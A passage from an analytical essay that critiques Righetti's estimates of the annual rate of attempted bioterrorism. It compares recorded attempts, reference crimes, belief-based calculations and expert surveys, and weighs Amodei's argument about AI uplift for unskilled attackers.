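The last column depends only on the length of the period. Thirty years without an attempt make it unlikely that either group produces more than about one attempt a decade. But there are so few biologists that one attempt a decade would be a high rate per person. Biologists could be over a hundred times as likely as other graduates to try, and thirty years could still easily pass without an attempt. Lowering the upper bound on their rate to 0.015 per million would take more than 1,300 years without an attempt.

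The bound looks much tighter for science graduates. But Righetti settles on a rate of 0.03 per million for them, twice the highest graduate figure in the table, which makes sense only if many attempts never become public.

### Attempts that nobody recorded

Ricin gives some idea of how many cases are missing from the public record. Righetti counts about eight public incidents in the United States this century, or 0.3 a year. Some of the experts he spoke to felt strongly that the true "intention rate" was above ten a year, more than 30 times as high.

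Eight is too low even for the public cases, since the sources below describe twelve. CNN lists the ricin letters of 2003 and 2004, which count here as one case, and the Las Vegas and Ohio discoveries. ABC 17 News adds two people who separately mailed ricin letters in 2013 and a Georgetown student who made ricin in his dormitory in 2014. East Texas Radio's *East Texas Man Sentenced for Unlawfully Possessing Ricin* describes a young Texan who had it at home in 2016. The U.S. Department of Justice announced two more cases in *Little Rock Man Indicted After Producing Deadly Toxin Ricin* and *Utah Man Charged in Seven-Count Federal Indictment*, although the Utah charges were for threats. It also prosecuted a woman who made ricin in Quebec and mailed it to Donald Trump in 2020. The last two cases are the one in WTVR's *Military veteran from Virginia pleads guilty to illegal possession of ricin*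 (2024) and the East Cleveland arrest.

Twelve cases in nearly 26 years is a little under one every two years, so the public record and the experts' view differ by a factor of about 20 instead of 30. Part of that gap is probably due to definitions, because most of the people in the public cases had made the poison or threatened someone with it, and someone can have the intention without doing either. Righetti does not name the experts or explain how they reached their figure.

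Some attempts are still very likely to be missing from the records. Righetti quotes an FBI report saying that American state and local authorities have no general duty to report ideological crimes they deal with themselves, and he adds that the police may prefer to keep some cases quiet. It is hard to tell whether the ricin ratio would hold for contagious pathogens. Federal investigators would probably take more interest in a serious attempt to build an epidemic virus than in a jar of ricin, but they would also have more reason to keep the attempt secret.

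If only one attempt in 20 became public, every upper bound in the table would be 20 times as high. The bound for American science graduates, based on thirty years without a recorded attempt, would rise from one attempt a decade to two a year. Righetti suggests that government agencies with access to private information have a better chance of narrowing the uncertainty. A count of closed investigations would help a lot.

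Abandoned plots are even harder to find, because a person who loses interest after a few weeks may leave no trace. Righetti found just three "proto-plots" among the cases he looked at, which he thinks is too few. Binder knows of 32 abandoned plots, only about 5 per cent of the events in the database. In 12 of them, the plotters went on to plan a conventional attack. A British couple in 2016, for example, began with ricin and moved on to a bomb. Binder thinks it possible, though nobody has shown it, that many successful conventional attackers first looked into chemical or biological weapons. If so, they would appear in the records as bombers or gunmen.

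### People who never tried

Even a perfect record of attempts would leave out most of the people who matter for AI policy, because someone who is sure they could never make a virus has no reason to try.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 Americans a year would spend a month on an attempt if they thought they had a one in ten chance of success, but only one does so while the chance seems to be one in ten thousand. A perfect record would show one attempt a year. If a chatbot then made one in ten seem realistic, attempts would rise fiftyfold, even though nobody's wishes had changed. If only two people would try at the better odds, the record up to that point would be the same, so nobody could tell from past attempts which case was true.

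A sceptic could answer that a lack of skill does not deter everyone. Binder finds that people who pursue these weapons generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. Twelve individuals in the database of perpetrators each killed at least five people, 203 in all, and only one of the twelve is known to have had an advanced education. If unskilled people often attempt things beyond their ability, the hidden group may be fairly small.

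But most of them did not attempt anything as hard as building a virus. About 77 per cent of the people in that database pursued or used chemicals, and slightly over half of those who pursued biological agents wanted toxins. This suggests that would-be poisoners choose what they think they can manage. If so, the lack of attempts with contagious agents is partly due to their difficulty. Or they may have chosen poisons because they wanted to kill particular people and had no use for an epidemic. The records seldom contain enough about motive to tell which explanation is right.

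Trained biologists have less reason to expect failure, but there are so few of them that 30 years without a recorded attempt is weak evidence of how many would want to cause mass death. Ordinary graduates are a large enough group to provide the person-years needed, but most would have expected to fail, which may have deterred those who wanted to try.

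## Estimating from other killings, beliefs and expert judgement

The record of attempts is too limited to give a reliable rate, so researchers also use evidence that is easier to collect. They look at how often people commit other kinds of murder, how many people hold beliefs that could justify an epidemic, and what experts think. Righetti uses all three. The figures for murders and beliefs are at least measured, though researchers have to guess when they extrapolate from them to epidemics, whereas a survey of experts collects only guesses.

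### Other kinds of killing

A reference class is a set of better-recorded events used to estimate how often an event with little or no record happens. Righetti uses plots to assassinate American presidents, mass shootings, murder-suicides by airline pilots, and serial killing. If attempts to cause an epidemic are, say, ten times rarer than one of these crimes, their rate is a tenth of that crime's rate.

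He takes the assassination plots from Wikipedia, which lists 32 since the Second World War. He assumes an average of 175 million American adults over those nearly 80 years, which comes to about 14 billion person-years. That is about one plot per 400 million person-years, or 0.0025 per million people a year, the figure in his appendix. In his main text, he instead gives about 32 plots in 400 million person-years, or 0.08 per million, which he rounds up to 0.1.

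The larger figure must be a mistake. At 0.08 per million, 175 million adults would produce 14 plots a year, or more than a thousand since the war. Righetti seems to have counted the 32 plots twice. The error matters because he relies on this crime more than any other. He assumes that people attempt epidemics about as often as Americans appear on the public list of presidential plotters. He reasons that bioterrorism is probably rarer than assassination, but that wanting to kill a sitting president is a very specific motive, and that the list must have missed some plots. This is sensible enough, but he has no data on how large either adjustment should be.

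For mass shootings he cites Grant Duwe's count of 845 in the United States from 1976 to 2018, of which 158 were in public. With 250 million adults, that is 0.08 per million adults a year for all mass shootings and 0.015 for public ones. The public rate seems the closer comparison because an epidemic also kills strangers. Another dataset roughly agrees. *The blood currency of suicidal mass shooters* (2023) uses records of 194 American mass shooters, but its text says they cover 1996 to 2023 and its title says 60 years. The shorter period would give 0.03 per million a year and the longer one 0.013. American rates can't simply be applied to other countries, because Duwe and colleagues later found that public mass shootings are four to six times as common in the United States as elsewhere.

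Pilots have a much higher rate. Righetti counts six attempts at murder-suicide by commercial pilots since 1970 and assumes about 333,000 pilots, which gives 0.33 attempts per million pilots a year. With only six cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.1 to 0.7. His figure is probably too low, if anything, because he uses a recent number of pilots for the whole period and there were fewer in the 1970s.

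He cites Michael Aamodt's figures for serial killers, which are 768 at the peak in the 1980s and 117 in the early 2010s. He converts these to about 0.3 and 0.05 per million people a year, which is correct only if each figure covers a full decade. If the second covers just a few years, the recent rate is higher. The data also seem to leave out killers who were never caught.

Righetti thinks epidemic attempts are at least ten times rarer than shootings, serial killings or pilot suicides, though the factor of ten is his own judgement. One of his reasons is that a pilot needs far less than a month to crash a plane. Dividing the crime rates by ten gives a ceiling of 0.03 per million from pilot suicides but only 0.0015 per million from public shootings, so the choice of crime alone changes the ceiling by a factor of about 20.

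### The share who would want an epidemic

The missing step is to calculate the attempt rate as *mq*/*s*, where *m* is the rate of some other crime, such as school shootings, *q* is the share of those criminals who would also spend a month trying to start an epidemic, and *s* is the share of all would-be epidemic makers who belong to that criminal group. Multiplying *m* by *q* gives the rate of people who would do both, and dividing by *s* adds those who would try to start an epidemic but would never commit the other crime. Epidemic attempts are more than ten times rarer than the other crime exactly when *q*/*s* is below 0.1.

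An estimate based on public mass shootings depends heavily on what share of shooters would have worked on an epidemic, and the record of shootings is the same whatever that share is. The United States had 158 such shootings in 43 years, or 3.7 a year. Suppose that half of all would-be epidemic makers are the kind of person who commits a mass shooting. If one shooter in ten would have worked on an epidemic, the country would have about three attempts every four years. At one in a thousand, it would have one every 135 years.

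Some research is loosely relevant to *q*. *Behavior Associations in Lone-Actor Terrorists* (2020) sorts 152 terrorists who acted alone after 11 September 2001 by what they did at the scene. It classes 54 of them, or 36 per cent, as "maximum damagers", who attacked civilians and killed many. Another 37 made symbolic attacks that killed few people or none, and 27 mainly wanted attention. The 36 per cent figure could overstate or understate the share who want mass death. A man who kills 20 people with a rifle may not want 10,000 dead, and an incompetent attacker who did want that could easily be among those who killed nobody.

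*The blood currency of suicidal mass shooters* found that suicidal shooters who died at the scene killed more people than those who survived, and explains this by suggesting that someone giving up their own life wants a "worthy trade" for it. If so, some shooters do want to kill as many people as they can. But a shooting is over within hours, and it is a large assumption that the same person would work for a month on something that would probably fail.

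People who work in biosecurity tend to think *q* is tiny. In *To Forecast AI's Impact on Biosecurity, We Asked*, Olvera interviewed several with decades of laboratory experience who, like Righetti, think another weapon would serve almost any real goal better. This is convincing for someone with a goal beyond the killing, but less so for someone like the Columbine killer Eric Harris.

A researcher could at least put an upper limit on *q* by reading the diaries, online posts and police files of all 158 public shooters. If none of them had ever shown an interest in causing an epidemic, the rule of three from the previous section would put the 95 per cent upper bound on the share at 3/158, or just under 2 per cent. At that bound, there would be about one such shooter every 14 years. But the researcher would learn little about shooters who never considered an epidemic because they knew they couldn't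 cause one.

Righetti also makes an estimate from people known to have wanted something like the end of humanity. From the four closest cases he could find, which include Harris and Ted Kaczynski, he judges that 0.5 to 3 people with science degrees would pursue an epidemic in a 20-year generation, or 0.001 to 0.007 per million graduates a year. This method nearly removes the problem of *q*, because the people on his list already had the motive or something close to it. But the estimate depends on four cases that he chose himself, and two of them are doubtful for the reasons given earlier.

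### From beliefs to attempts

Another approach is to start with everyone who holds a belief that could justify an epidemic and work down to those who would act on it. Righetti does this in five steps, each with a low and a high value. The table shows the range for each step and the result of taking the middle. The middle here is the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two values, because in most steps the high value is many times the low one.

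| Step | Range | Americans left at the middle value |
|---|---|---|
| People aged 15 to 64 | 210 million | 210 million |
| Hold a belief that could justify an epidemic | 0.05% to 0.5% | 330,000 |
| Support a violent version of it | 2% to 8%, times an extra factor of 1 to 4 | 27,000 |
| Act violently in a given year | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 6,000 | 0.45 |
| Choose an epidemic for the violence | 10% to 50% | 0.1 |

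The result is one attempt every ten years, or 0.0005 per million people a year. When Righetti varies all the steps at once, he gets a range of 0.00002 to 0.01 per million. He regards the estimate as a lower bound because it covers only three kinds of belief (misanthropic, radical environmentalist and apocalyptic) and leaves out killers with no ideology.

Righetti estimates the number of believers partly from Reddit. He notes that the main environmental forum has about 1.6 million members and that the forums for misanthropes and anti-natalists have 90,000 to 200,000, or 5 to 12 per cent as many. Pollsters find 20 to 40 million environmentalists in the United States, so the same proportion would give one to four million misanthropes. But his final figure for all three kinds of belief together is only 450,000, and he doesn't explain the reduction. Presumably he is allowing for jokers and trolls,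 in which case he is guessing how many there are.

### Why surveys can't find one person in a million

People who want to kill most of humanity are too rare for an opinion poll to measure, though a poll may seem an obvious improvement on Reddit. Political scientists who study the "need for chaos" already ask similar questions, such as whether people agree that society should be burned to the ground. Someone who agrees may only be furious with politicians, and even asking explicitly about killing most of humanity would not overcome the problem of rarity.

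Suppose one person in a million wants humanity destroyed, and a pollster asks 10,000 people whether they do. There is a 99 per cent chance that the sample contains no such person. But if one respondent in a hundred clicks at random or answers as a joke, and half of these say yes, the pollster will count about 50 people who want humanity destroyed. The reported rate will be 0.5 per cent, which is 5,000 times the true one.

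A larger sample doesn't help, because the number of careless answers grows with it. If the pollster asked all 260 million American adults, there would be about 260 sincere answers and 1.3 million false ones. Questions that test whether people are paying attention help, but even if they caught 99 of every 100 careless respondents, 50 false answers would remain for every sincere one. Some people who really want an epidemic would surely also lie to a pollster.

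The problem is manageable for more common opinions. Righetti's low estimate of the share of people who support violence, 2 per cent, comes from a study by Sean Westwood and colleagues of how many Americans think political murder is justified, adjusted for inattentive respondents. An error of half a percentage point is tolerable when the true figure is around one in fifty, but it would make up almost all of the result if the true figure were one in a million. Polls can therefore help estimate how many people approve of violence, but not how many want an epidemic.

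### How often believers act

The share of believers who turn to violence has the widest range in Righetti's calculation. He bases it on groups that mostly don't want an epidemic but have left better records. He estimates that 185,000 people in the United States think suicide bombing in defence of Islam is justified. About 29 Americans a year joined jihadist organisations abroad, or one in 6,300 of these supporters. Counting deadly attacks at home instead gives one in 115,500. For the American far right, one supporter in 22,000 is involved in an attack or plot each year, and one in 650,000 in a killing. In Britain, he counts one criminal charge a year for every 828 supporters of disruptive environmental protest, and one killing for every 4.5 million.

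The range he settles on, one in 6,000 to one in 600,000, therefore runs from people who join an organisation to people who kill somebody. Neither act is much like working alone on a virus for a month. Joining takes commitment, but the recruit has comrades and a leader, and a killing may take only an afternoon.

British figures from the years after the London bombings of July 2005 suggest a far higher rate. *Targeting by Transnational Terrorist Groups* (2010) quotes a security official who said the authorities knew of about 200 networks with more than 1,600 people plotting or assisting terrorist acts, while over 100,000 British citizens thought the bombings were justified. At least 1.6 per cent of supporters were therefore involved in some way, with about eight people to a plot. Using that percentage in Righetti's calculation instead of his middle value of one in 60,000 raises the result from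 0.1 to nearly 100 people.

The two figures are not quite comparable. The British one counts everyone involved at one moment, including people who only helped, while Righetti's counts new violent acts in a year. Jihadists in Britain also had networks that could recruit them and keep them going, which a lone misanthrope lacks. A lower rate is probably right for lone actors, but the comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the group chosen.

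The last step is to estimate the share of violent believers who would choose an epidemic, the same unmeasured *q* as before. Righetti puts it at 10 to 50 per cent and calls it highly uncertain. That looks high, given that Kaczynski, James Lee and the Palm Springs bomber all chose other methods. Torres thinks an eco-anarchist like Kaczynski might turn to a designed pathogen, which could bring down civilisation without killing everyone. A negative utilitarian would have less use for a weapon that leaves many survivors in misery.

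If the share were 1 per cent, the middle estimate would fall from one attempt in ten years to one in about 220 years. The method also leaves out some ideologies and killers who have no ideology, which makes its estimate too low, but too high a value for *q* could easily raise the estimate by more. It is therefore doubtful that the method gives a lower bound.

### Asking experts

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions about world events). Respondents estimated what proportion of various groups would, during 2026, spend at least a month trying to make an epidemic weapon with a real intention of killing more than 10,000 people. This is very nearly the definition of the attempt rate, so in principle the survey is the only method that measures the right quantity.

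According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the 46 experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, attendees of workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of these experts, 59 per cent said they had expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78 per cent had a doctorate. The superforecasters had done well in geopolitical forecasting tournaments.

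Righetti reports the answers on motive in his risk assessment. The central estimate was that 10 in every million wet-lab biology PhDs would make such an attempt in the year, with a range of 0.03 to 33. For people without that training, it was 0.1 per million, with a range of 0.01 to 10. His main text gives different ranges, 1 to 100 per million for the biologists and 0.01 to 100 for science graduates, and he doesn't explain the difference. In both versions, the highest answer for people without a biology doctorate is at least a thousand times the lowest.

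He treats all of this as an upper bound because he finds some answers unreasonably high and suspects that the respondents misread the question. Two answers implied a rate of one in a thousand, which would mean 150 people a year among American wet-lab biologists alone and 20,000 among science graduates. He is surely right to disregard those answers. But a few absurdly high answers hardly move a median, so they are no reason to think that the central estimates are too high.

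A better reason is that no attempt has become public, although one in 100,000 would mean about 1.5 attempts a year among American wet-lab biologists, or 45 in 30 years. The upper bound from 30 years without a recorded attempt was 0.7 per million, well below the survey's 10. For science graduates, the bound was 0.005 and the survey's figure was 0.1. Both of the survey's central answers could still be true, but only if about 19 in 20 attempts never became public, which is roughly the proportion that some experts' views on ricin implied.

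Very small probabilities are also hard to think about. As a percentage, one in 100,000 is 0.001 per cent, which may feel close to zero to someone filling in a form. When Righetti later asked a separate panel to review his own estimates, he gave them familiar comparisons. About one American in 60,000 is a neurosurgeon, and the yearly chance of being struck by lightning is about one in a million. The survey's central answer implies that biologists working to cause an epidemic are more than half as common among biologists as neurosurgeons are among Americans. If respondents had seen this comparison, they might have chosen a lower number.

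It is also unclear whether these experts know much about the question. The institute recruited them for their knowledge of biology and biosecurity, and neither field is mainly about why people kill. Selection may also have skewed their answers, because people who attend workshops on AI and biological weapons probably worry about them more than most biologists do. *We don't know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics* nevertheless describes the sampling as far less biased than that of an earlier survey, which had few respondents, who were chosen because they already worried about human extinction.

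A later survey tested some forecasters on a question with a known answer. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the success rates in the Active Site trial. The actual rates were about 7 per cent with only the internet and 5 per cent with AI models. The median virologist predicted 30 and 40 per cent, and the median superforecaster 8 and 16. The groups were small and the differences between them noisy, but virologists at least showed no advantage on a question about their own subject. Their views on motive, which is outside their subject and where nobody will ever be able to score their predictions, deserve no more trust.

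Parry and colleagues also found that forecasts of the risk of an outbreak moved closer together after respondents had seen the trial's results and one another's answers. The trial did not settle the matter, because it had nothing to do with motive, so the narrower disagreement is not reassuring. Respondents may simply have moved towards the group's answers.

### The rates side by side

The table converts the estimates to the same unit and shows how many people a year each estimate implies among the roughly 20 million American science graduates who could afford an attempt. The rows for other crimes give the rate of the crime itself, without lowering it to account for epidemics being rarer.

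| Evidence | Group it comes from | Rate per million a year | Among 20 million graduates, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attempts | US science graduates | 0.002 to 0.01 | 0.04 to 0.2 |
| Presidential assassination plots, corrected | US adults | 0.0025 | 0.05 |
| The same plots, as in Righetti's main text | US adults | 0.08 | 1.6 |
| Public mass shootings | US adults | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| All mass shootings | US adults | 0.08 | 1.6 |
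| Serial killing | US adults | 0.05 to 0.3 | 1 to 6 |
| Murder-suicide by pilots | Commercial pilots worldwide | 0.33 | 7 |
| Cases close to wanting humanity's end | US science graduates | 0.001 to 0.007 | 0.02 to 0.14 |
| Beliefs | US residents aged 15 to 64 | 0.0005 (0.00002 to 0.01) | 0.01 (0.0004 to 0.2) |
| Survey, people without a biology doctorate | The same | 0.1 (0.01 to 10, or up to 100) | 2 (0.2 to 200, or up to 2,000) |
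| Survey, wet-lab biology PhDs | The same | 10 (0.03 to 33, or up to 100) | Does not apply; 1.5 among 150,000 PhDs |

With the biologists excluded, the highest estimate of the attempt rate is five million times the lowest. The central estimates are closer, but the one from the survey is still 200 times the one from beliefs. Among American science graduates, that is the difference between two attempts a year and one a century. Any single figure therefore depends mostly on the method used to estimate it.

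Recorded attempts, corrected assassination plots and the cases of people who came close to wanting humanity's end all give estimates between 0.001 and 0.01 per million. This agreement should not reassure us much. Righetti included the plots only because he judged them to be about as common as epidemic attempts, and he also judged which of the other cases were relevant. If he is too ready, or too reluctant, to believe that a violent person would want an epidemic, all three estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The survey is not fully independent either, because he helped to write it.

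Righetti's single estimate in his main text is 0.03 per million, 30 times the rate in his appendix, which is one in a billion, or 0.001 per million. He says he gave the reference classes more weight than the survey. If the assassination rate is 0.1 per million, 0.03 falls well within the range of those classes. But with the rate corrected to 0.0025, none of his estimates outside the survey exceeds 0.01, so the 0.03 must depend on the survey or on a large allowance for unrecorded attempts.

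A single figure can also be either a median or a mean, and the two differ greatly when the range is this wide. In the calculation from beliefs, the median is 0.1 attempts a year across the American population, but the mean is 0.46, because the small chance that the true rate is very high raises the mean much more than the median. Righetti describes 0.1 as the number he expects to see, but a government estimating expected deaths by multiplying attempts by deaths per attempt would need the mean.

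## Whether skill and the wish to kill go together

A virologist who wants to cause an epidemic is far more dangerous than a beginner who wants to, so the risk depends heavily on how likely skilled people are to try. Righetti assumes a different rate for each of three groups. Each year, 0.3 per million wet-lab biology PhDs would make a serious attempt, compared with 0.03 per million science graduates and 0.01 per million other people. By these figures, a biology PhD is thirty times as likely to try as someone without a science degree. Amodei expects something closer to the reverse, and writes that ability and motive "may even be negatively correlated".

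Neither has much data. Righetti puts the biologists' rate between 0.03 and 3. He gives graduates and everyone else the same range, 0.003 to 0.3, even though his central figure for graduates is three times his figure for everyone else. His ranking of the groups is therefore mostly a judgement.

### Reasons to expect them apart

Amodei thinks people with the skill to build a pathogen are less likely to want to kill, because a doctorate takes self-discipline and leads to a career. Four of the eleven reviewers of Righetti's model thought people with technical degrees were less likely to turn to violence, and two argued the opposite. One of the four reasoned that such people probably earn more and are less prone to religious extremism.

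The lack of attacks by biologists is at most weak evidence for Amodei's view, because there are so few biologists. Even at Righetti's higher rate, American wet-lab PhDs would make only one attempt every 22 years on average, so there would be about a one in four chance of no attempts in 30 years.

Research on people who kill alone is more plentiful. It would show a negative correlation between skill and violence only if killers were less able than the people around them. Transformer describes the average American mass shooter as a lone white man in his mid-thirties without particular expertise or resources, but most shooters would lack expertise even if skill and violence were unrelated, because most people do. Righetti cites one small difference in ability, an average IQ of 94.5 among serial killers, compared with 98 for Americans in general.

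Lone actors seem to be worse than groups at getting unusual weapons. In the Maryland database, 21 of the 82 individuals (26 per cent) obtained the weapon they sought, compared with just under half in the remaining cases, nearly all of which involved groups. For biological agents alone, the success rate was about one in five for both, with individuals succeeding in 10 of 48 cases and everyone else in 16 of 82. Most of those 48 individuals wanted toxins, however, so their results are weak evidence of anyone's ability to make a virus.

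Many lone attackers also give themselves away. One study that Righetti cites found that 26 per cent had told somebody specifically what they planned to do, and another found that 76 per cent had leaked something. But American lone attackers were arrested an average of 1,900 days after their first preparations, compared with 370 days for groups, which suggests that not all of them are incompetent. Righetti adds that it is unclear how much illegal activity they engaged in during that time. All these studies also cover only people who were eventually identified. If skilled killers are harder to catch, as Amodei believes, the known cases will make lone attackers look less competent than they are.

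### Reasons to expect them together

If Bruce Ivins did send the anthrax letters, he is the obvious counterexample, though only a single case. He was a microbiologist who studied anthrax for a living, and his career did not restrain him. If he acted to save his vaccine research, having something to lose was part of his motive.

Aum Shinrikyo had trained scientists as well. Seiichi Endo, whom Amodei mistakenly calls the cult's leader, had studied virology at Kyoto University. Amodei says that Endo tried to produce anthrax and a contagious virus, but even he lacked the expertise and resources to succeed. The cult made a nerve agent but bungled the attack with it. One of Righetti's reviewers said that someone who can handle the science may be terrible at operational security.

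Aum is weak evidence on whether the same person is likely to have both the wish to kill and the skill, because Asahara had the grand plan and people like Endo did the laboratory work. An organisation can recruit people with the skill it needs, which a lone actor cannot do. Amodei fears a future in which a chatbot gives a loner the expertise that Endo was supposed to give Asahara.

In *Why are there so many engineers among Islamic radicals?*, Gambetta and Hertog (2009) compiled the largest body of data on education and violence, a list of 404 members of violent Islamist groups in the Muslim world. Of the 284 whose level of education they found, 69 per cent had been to university, whereas the enrolment rate in the Arab world in the 1980s was about 12 per cent. Of the 178 whose subject they found, 78 (44 per cent) had studied engineering, compared with about 18 per cent of male students in the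 same countries. Gambetta and Hertog describe engineers as three to four times as common as expected. That is correct for the odds, but the share is about two and a half times as high.

Press coverage of their later book used bigger numbers. Times Higher Education's *Engineers more likely to be violent extremists, book claims* reported that extremists from Muslim countries were 17 times as likely as the general population to have an engineering qualification, while Maclean's *Why do so many jihadis have engineering degrees?* put the figure at 14. Most of the general population never went to university, so comparing extremists with it mixes the effect of being a student with the effect of choosing engineering. The comparison with other students is more useful for the question of skill.

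Graduates are much less prominent among jihadists in the West. The 2009 article covers 265 people involved in plots there, and only 33 are known to have attended university. Another 38 had known occupations, none of them professional. Engineers are still overrepresented among those who did study. IMechE, the British engineers' institution, reports that 45 per cent of 71 Western-based jihadists with a known higher education had enrolled in engineering at some point, compared with 16.2 per cent of students generally.

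These findings show that people can join violent movements despite years of demanding study, but not that technical skill attracts people to violence. Gambetta and Hertog, in *Engineers of jihad*, found no engineers among left-wing extremists, a group in which students of the humanities and social sciences are prominent. They also found no sign that Islamist groups recruited engineers for their skills. Only 23 of the 178 Islamists in the 2009 article, or 13 per cent, had studied medicine, pharmacology or the basic sciences, which are closer to virology than engineering is. About 10 per cent of male students in Egypt and Jordan took those subjects, so future doctors and scientists were at most slightly over-represented. Most of these militants also wanted their own community to survive and rule, so we can learn little from them about people who would welcome an epidemic.

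Gambetta and Hertog attribute the excess of engineers to a preference for order, combined with frustrated ambition in countries where good jobs were scarce. Saudi Arabia fits the second part of this explanation, since Good Authority's *This is the group that's surprisingly prone to violent extremism* notes that engineers easily find good work there and that relatively few Saudi radicals are engineers. This partly supports Amodei's argument. A good career may well hold people back, but the training for one can breed resentment if the career never comes. One of Righetti's reviewers similarly suggested that cuts to science funding in the United States may have made radicalisation more likely.

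### Wishing and trying

Experts told Righetti that biologists might be more likely than others to attempt an attack because they are more aware of the option and have a better chance of success. He finds it intuitive that someone who expects a year's work to have a 1 per cent chance of success will be less inclined to start than someone who expects three months' work to have a 20 per cent chance. Respondents to the survey in the previous section went further than Righetti, and their central answers made biologists a hundred times as likely to try as people without their training.

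Both reasons are about who would try, whereas Amodei's claim is about who has the wish. A group in which the wish is more common can still make fewer attempts per person. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one biologist in a million wants to cause an epidemic in a given year, and that 30 per cent of those biologists try. Among people without a science degree, suppose that three in a million want to, but only one in 300 of them tries, because the rest think it hopeless. The attempt rates are then 0.3 and 0.01 per million, which are Righetti's figures, even though the wish is three times as common among the unskilled. If a chatbot persuaded the unskilled that they could succeed, their attempt rate could overtake the biologists'.

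Having the means at hand might matter a lot. Commercial pilots have trained for years and have good jobs to lose, yet their rate of attempted murder-suicide is about twenty times the American rate of public mass shootings. This is a reason to doubt that training and a career prevent mass murder, but crashing a plane takes so little time that we can't infer the rate for biologists from the rate for pilots.

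Righetti also assumes that skill and intent are unrelated within each group, since his model multiplies the share who could make a virus by the share who would try. The model predicts too many successes if the science graduates who want an epidemic are less capable than their classmates, and too few if those who try are mainly the ones with good reason to expect success. He suggests that future work could link skill and intent in a formal model.

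### Who gets into the record

Amodei explains the number of educated terrorists as a selection effect. If a successful attack takes great ability, then the people who succeed must have it, even if ability and motive are negatively correlated in the population as a whole. Suppose a country has 1 million skilled and 100 million unskilled people, and the wish to cause mass death occurs in 10 per million of the skilled and 20 per million of the unskilled. Half of the skilled people with the wish get far enough to be noticed, but only one in 2,000 of the unskilled people with it do. Five of the six people noticed would then be skilled.

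| | Have the wish | Get far enough to be noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 10 | 5 |
| Unskilled | 2,000 | 1 |

Skilled people are half as likely as unskilled people to want to kill, and more than 99 per cent of those who want to are unskilled. But five of the six attackers on record are skilled, so dividing the cases by the size of each group makes skilled people look 500 times as dangerous as the unskilled.

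The logic is sound, but it doesn't explain the high share of engineers very well. Gambetta and Hertog counted members of violent groups whether or not they had carried out a difficult attack, and most of the attacks used fairly simple technology, so nobody needed a degree to be counted. They acknowledge that low-ranking members were less likely to have published biographies, which may have inflated the share of graduates. But it is hard to see why that would have inflated the share of engineers among those graduates.

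Selection could matter more in Righetti's evidence on biological cases. He assumes, on thin data, that half of the 13 individuals who pursued something other than a toxin had science degrees. Since his model contains ten times as many other people as science graduates, that would make graduates ten times as likely to appear in the record. His own rates for the two groups differ only by a factor of three. That caution makes sense, because people with degrees may have got further before they gave up, and so been more likely to be recorded.

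Selection can explain only so much, because failed attempts can attract attention too, and most of the people in Binder's records have little relevant skill. The records could be missing unskilled people who gave up on a contagious agent before anyone noticed, but they would look the same if hardly any unskilled people had wanted one.

### Rates and totals

If Righetti's rates are right, Amodei's premise is wrong about who is most likely to try, but it can still be right that most would-be attackers are not trained biologists. Righetti's model has about 150,000 wet-lab biology PhDs, 20 million science graduates and 200 million other people, so fewer than one person in a thousand is a trained biologist. At his rates, the other two groups would together make nearly 60 attempts for every one by a biologist. With the survey's central answers, they would still make about 15. Biologists would account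 for half of all attempts only if each were nearly 1,500 times as likely to try as the average person outside the group, and none of the central estimates is close to that.

Most of the biosecurity experts who spoke to Transformer were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about novices, and the article argues that a disgruntled virology postdoc with AI is more likely to succeed than an untrained person with AI. This is consistent with the totals, because a small skilled group can account for much of the risk if everyone else nearly always fails. The larger, unskilled group matters more as its chance of success rises.

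The claim about totals is enough for Amodei's main argument. A model that could turn anyone into a virologist would give the skill to nearly all the people who want to misuse it, even if biologists were somewhat more murderous than average. But Amodei also predicts that "a substantial population" of less able people would begin to kill if lack of ability no longer stopped them. The totals can't support that prediction, because they show only what share of would-be attackers are unskilled, not how many there are. Even if just three people in the world wanted an epidemic, probably all three would be unskilled.

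## Whether they would choose a pathogen and keep at it

Even if nearly everyone who wants mass death is unskilled, a model that could teach them matters only if they would use it to make a pathogen. Amodei says the best objection to his argument is that they might not, and that he has rarely seen anyone raise it. A biological attack could easily infect the attacker, is hard to aim at particular people, and doesn't fit the military-style fantasies of many violent people. It would also take months, even with a model explaining each step, and most disturbed people may not have the patience.

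In reply, he says that a loner's motives can change for any reason or none, and that ideological terrorists, such as the September 11 hijackers, often put in a lot of time and effort. Attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. Progress in biology might also make more selective attacks possible, which would remove one of the drawbacks of using a pathogen. He also writes that the wish to kill as many people as possible, however rare, "only has to materialize once".

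The wish to cause mass death needs to arise only once if nearly everyone who has it succeeds. Otherwise it has to arise many times, in people who also choose a pathogen and keep working on it. Unpredictable motives don't clearly support Amodei's position either, because a wish that arises for no reason may also go away during months of dull, unsuccessful work.

The objection combines a claim about choice of weapon with a claim about patience. The attempt rate counts only people who spend at least a month on a pathogen, so it already excludes anyone who would rather use a gun. Lowering it again because most killers prefer guns would count that preference twice. Patience needs a separate adjustment because the attempt rate counts someone who gives up after five weeks the same as someone who works for two years.

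### The choice of weapon

Terrorists do not necessarily take up a weapon just because it is deadly. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that several senior American public figures and political scientists once predicted a mass-casualty attack with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years. They were wrong, at least about biological weapons in the United States, but that does not show whether terrorists lacked the wish or the ability.

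The best evidence on lone actors comes from an early version of the Maryland database. In *An Army of One*, Ackerman and Pinson (2014) compared individuals and small independent cells with formal terrorist organisations. They found that the individuals and cells largely matched their ambitions with these weapons to their abilities. START's *CBRN terrorism by non-state actors*, a summary of a talk Pinson gave at the Maryland research consortium, reports that lone actors and cells accounted for 14 per cent of 458 events between 1990 and 2011, or about 64. About 51 per cent of their events ended in an attack, compared with 42 per cent for organisations, but their weapons were less sophisticated. With so few events, the difference in attack rates could easily be due to chance, though we would expect it if lone actors pick projects they can finish.

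A sceptic can take this as evidence that loners will stay with simple weapons. But if their ambitions depend on their abilities, they may become more ambitious when a model makes a harder weapon manageable.

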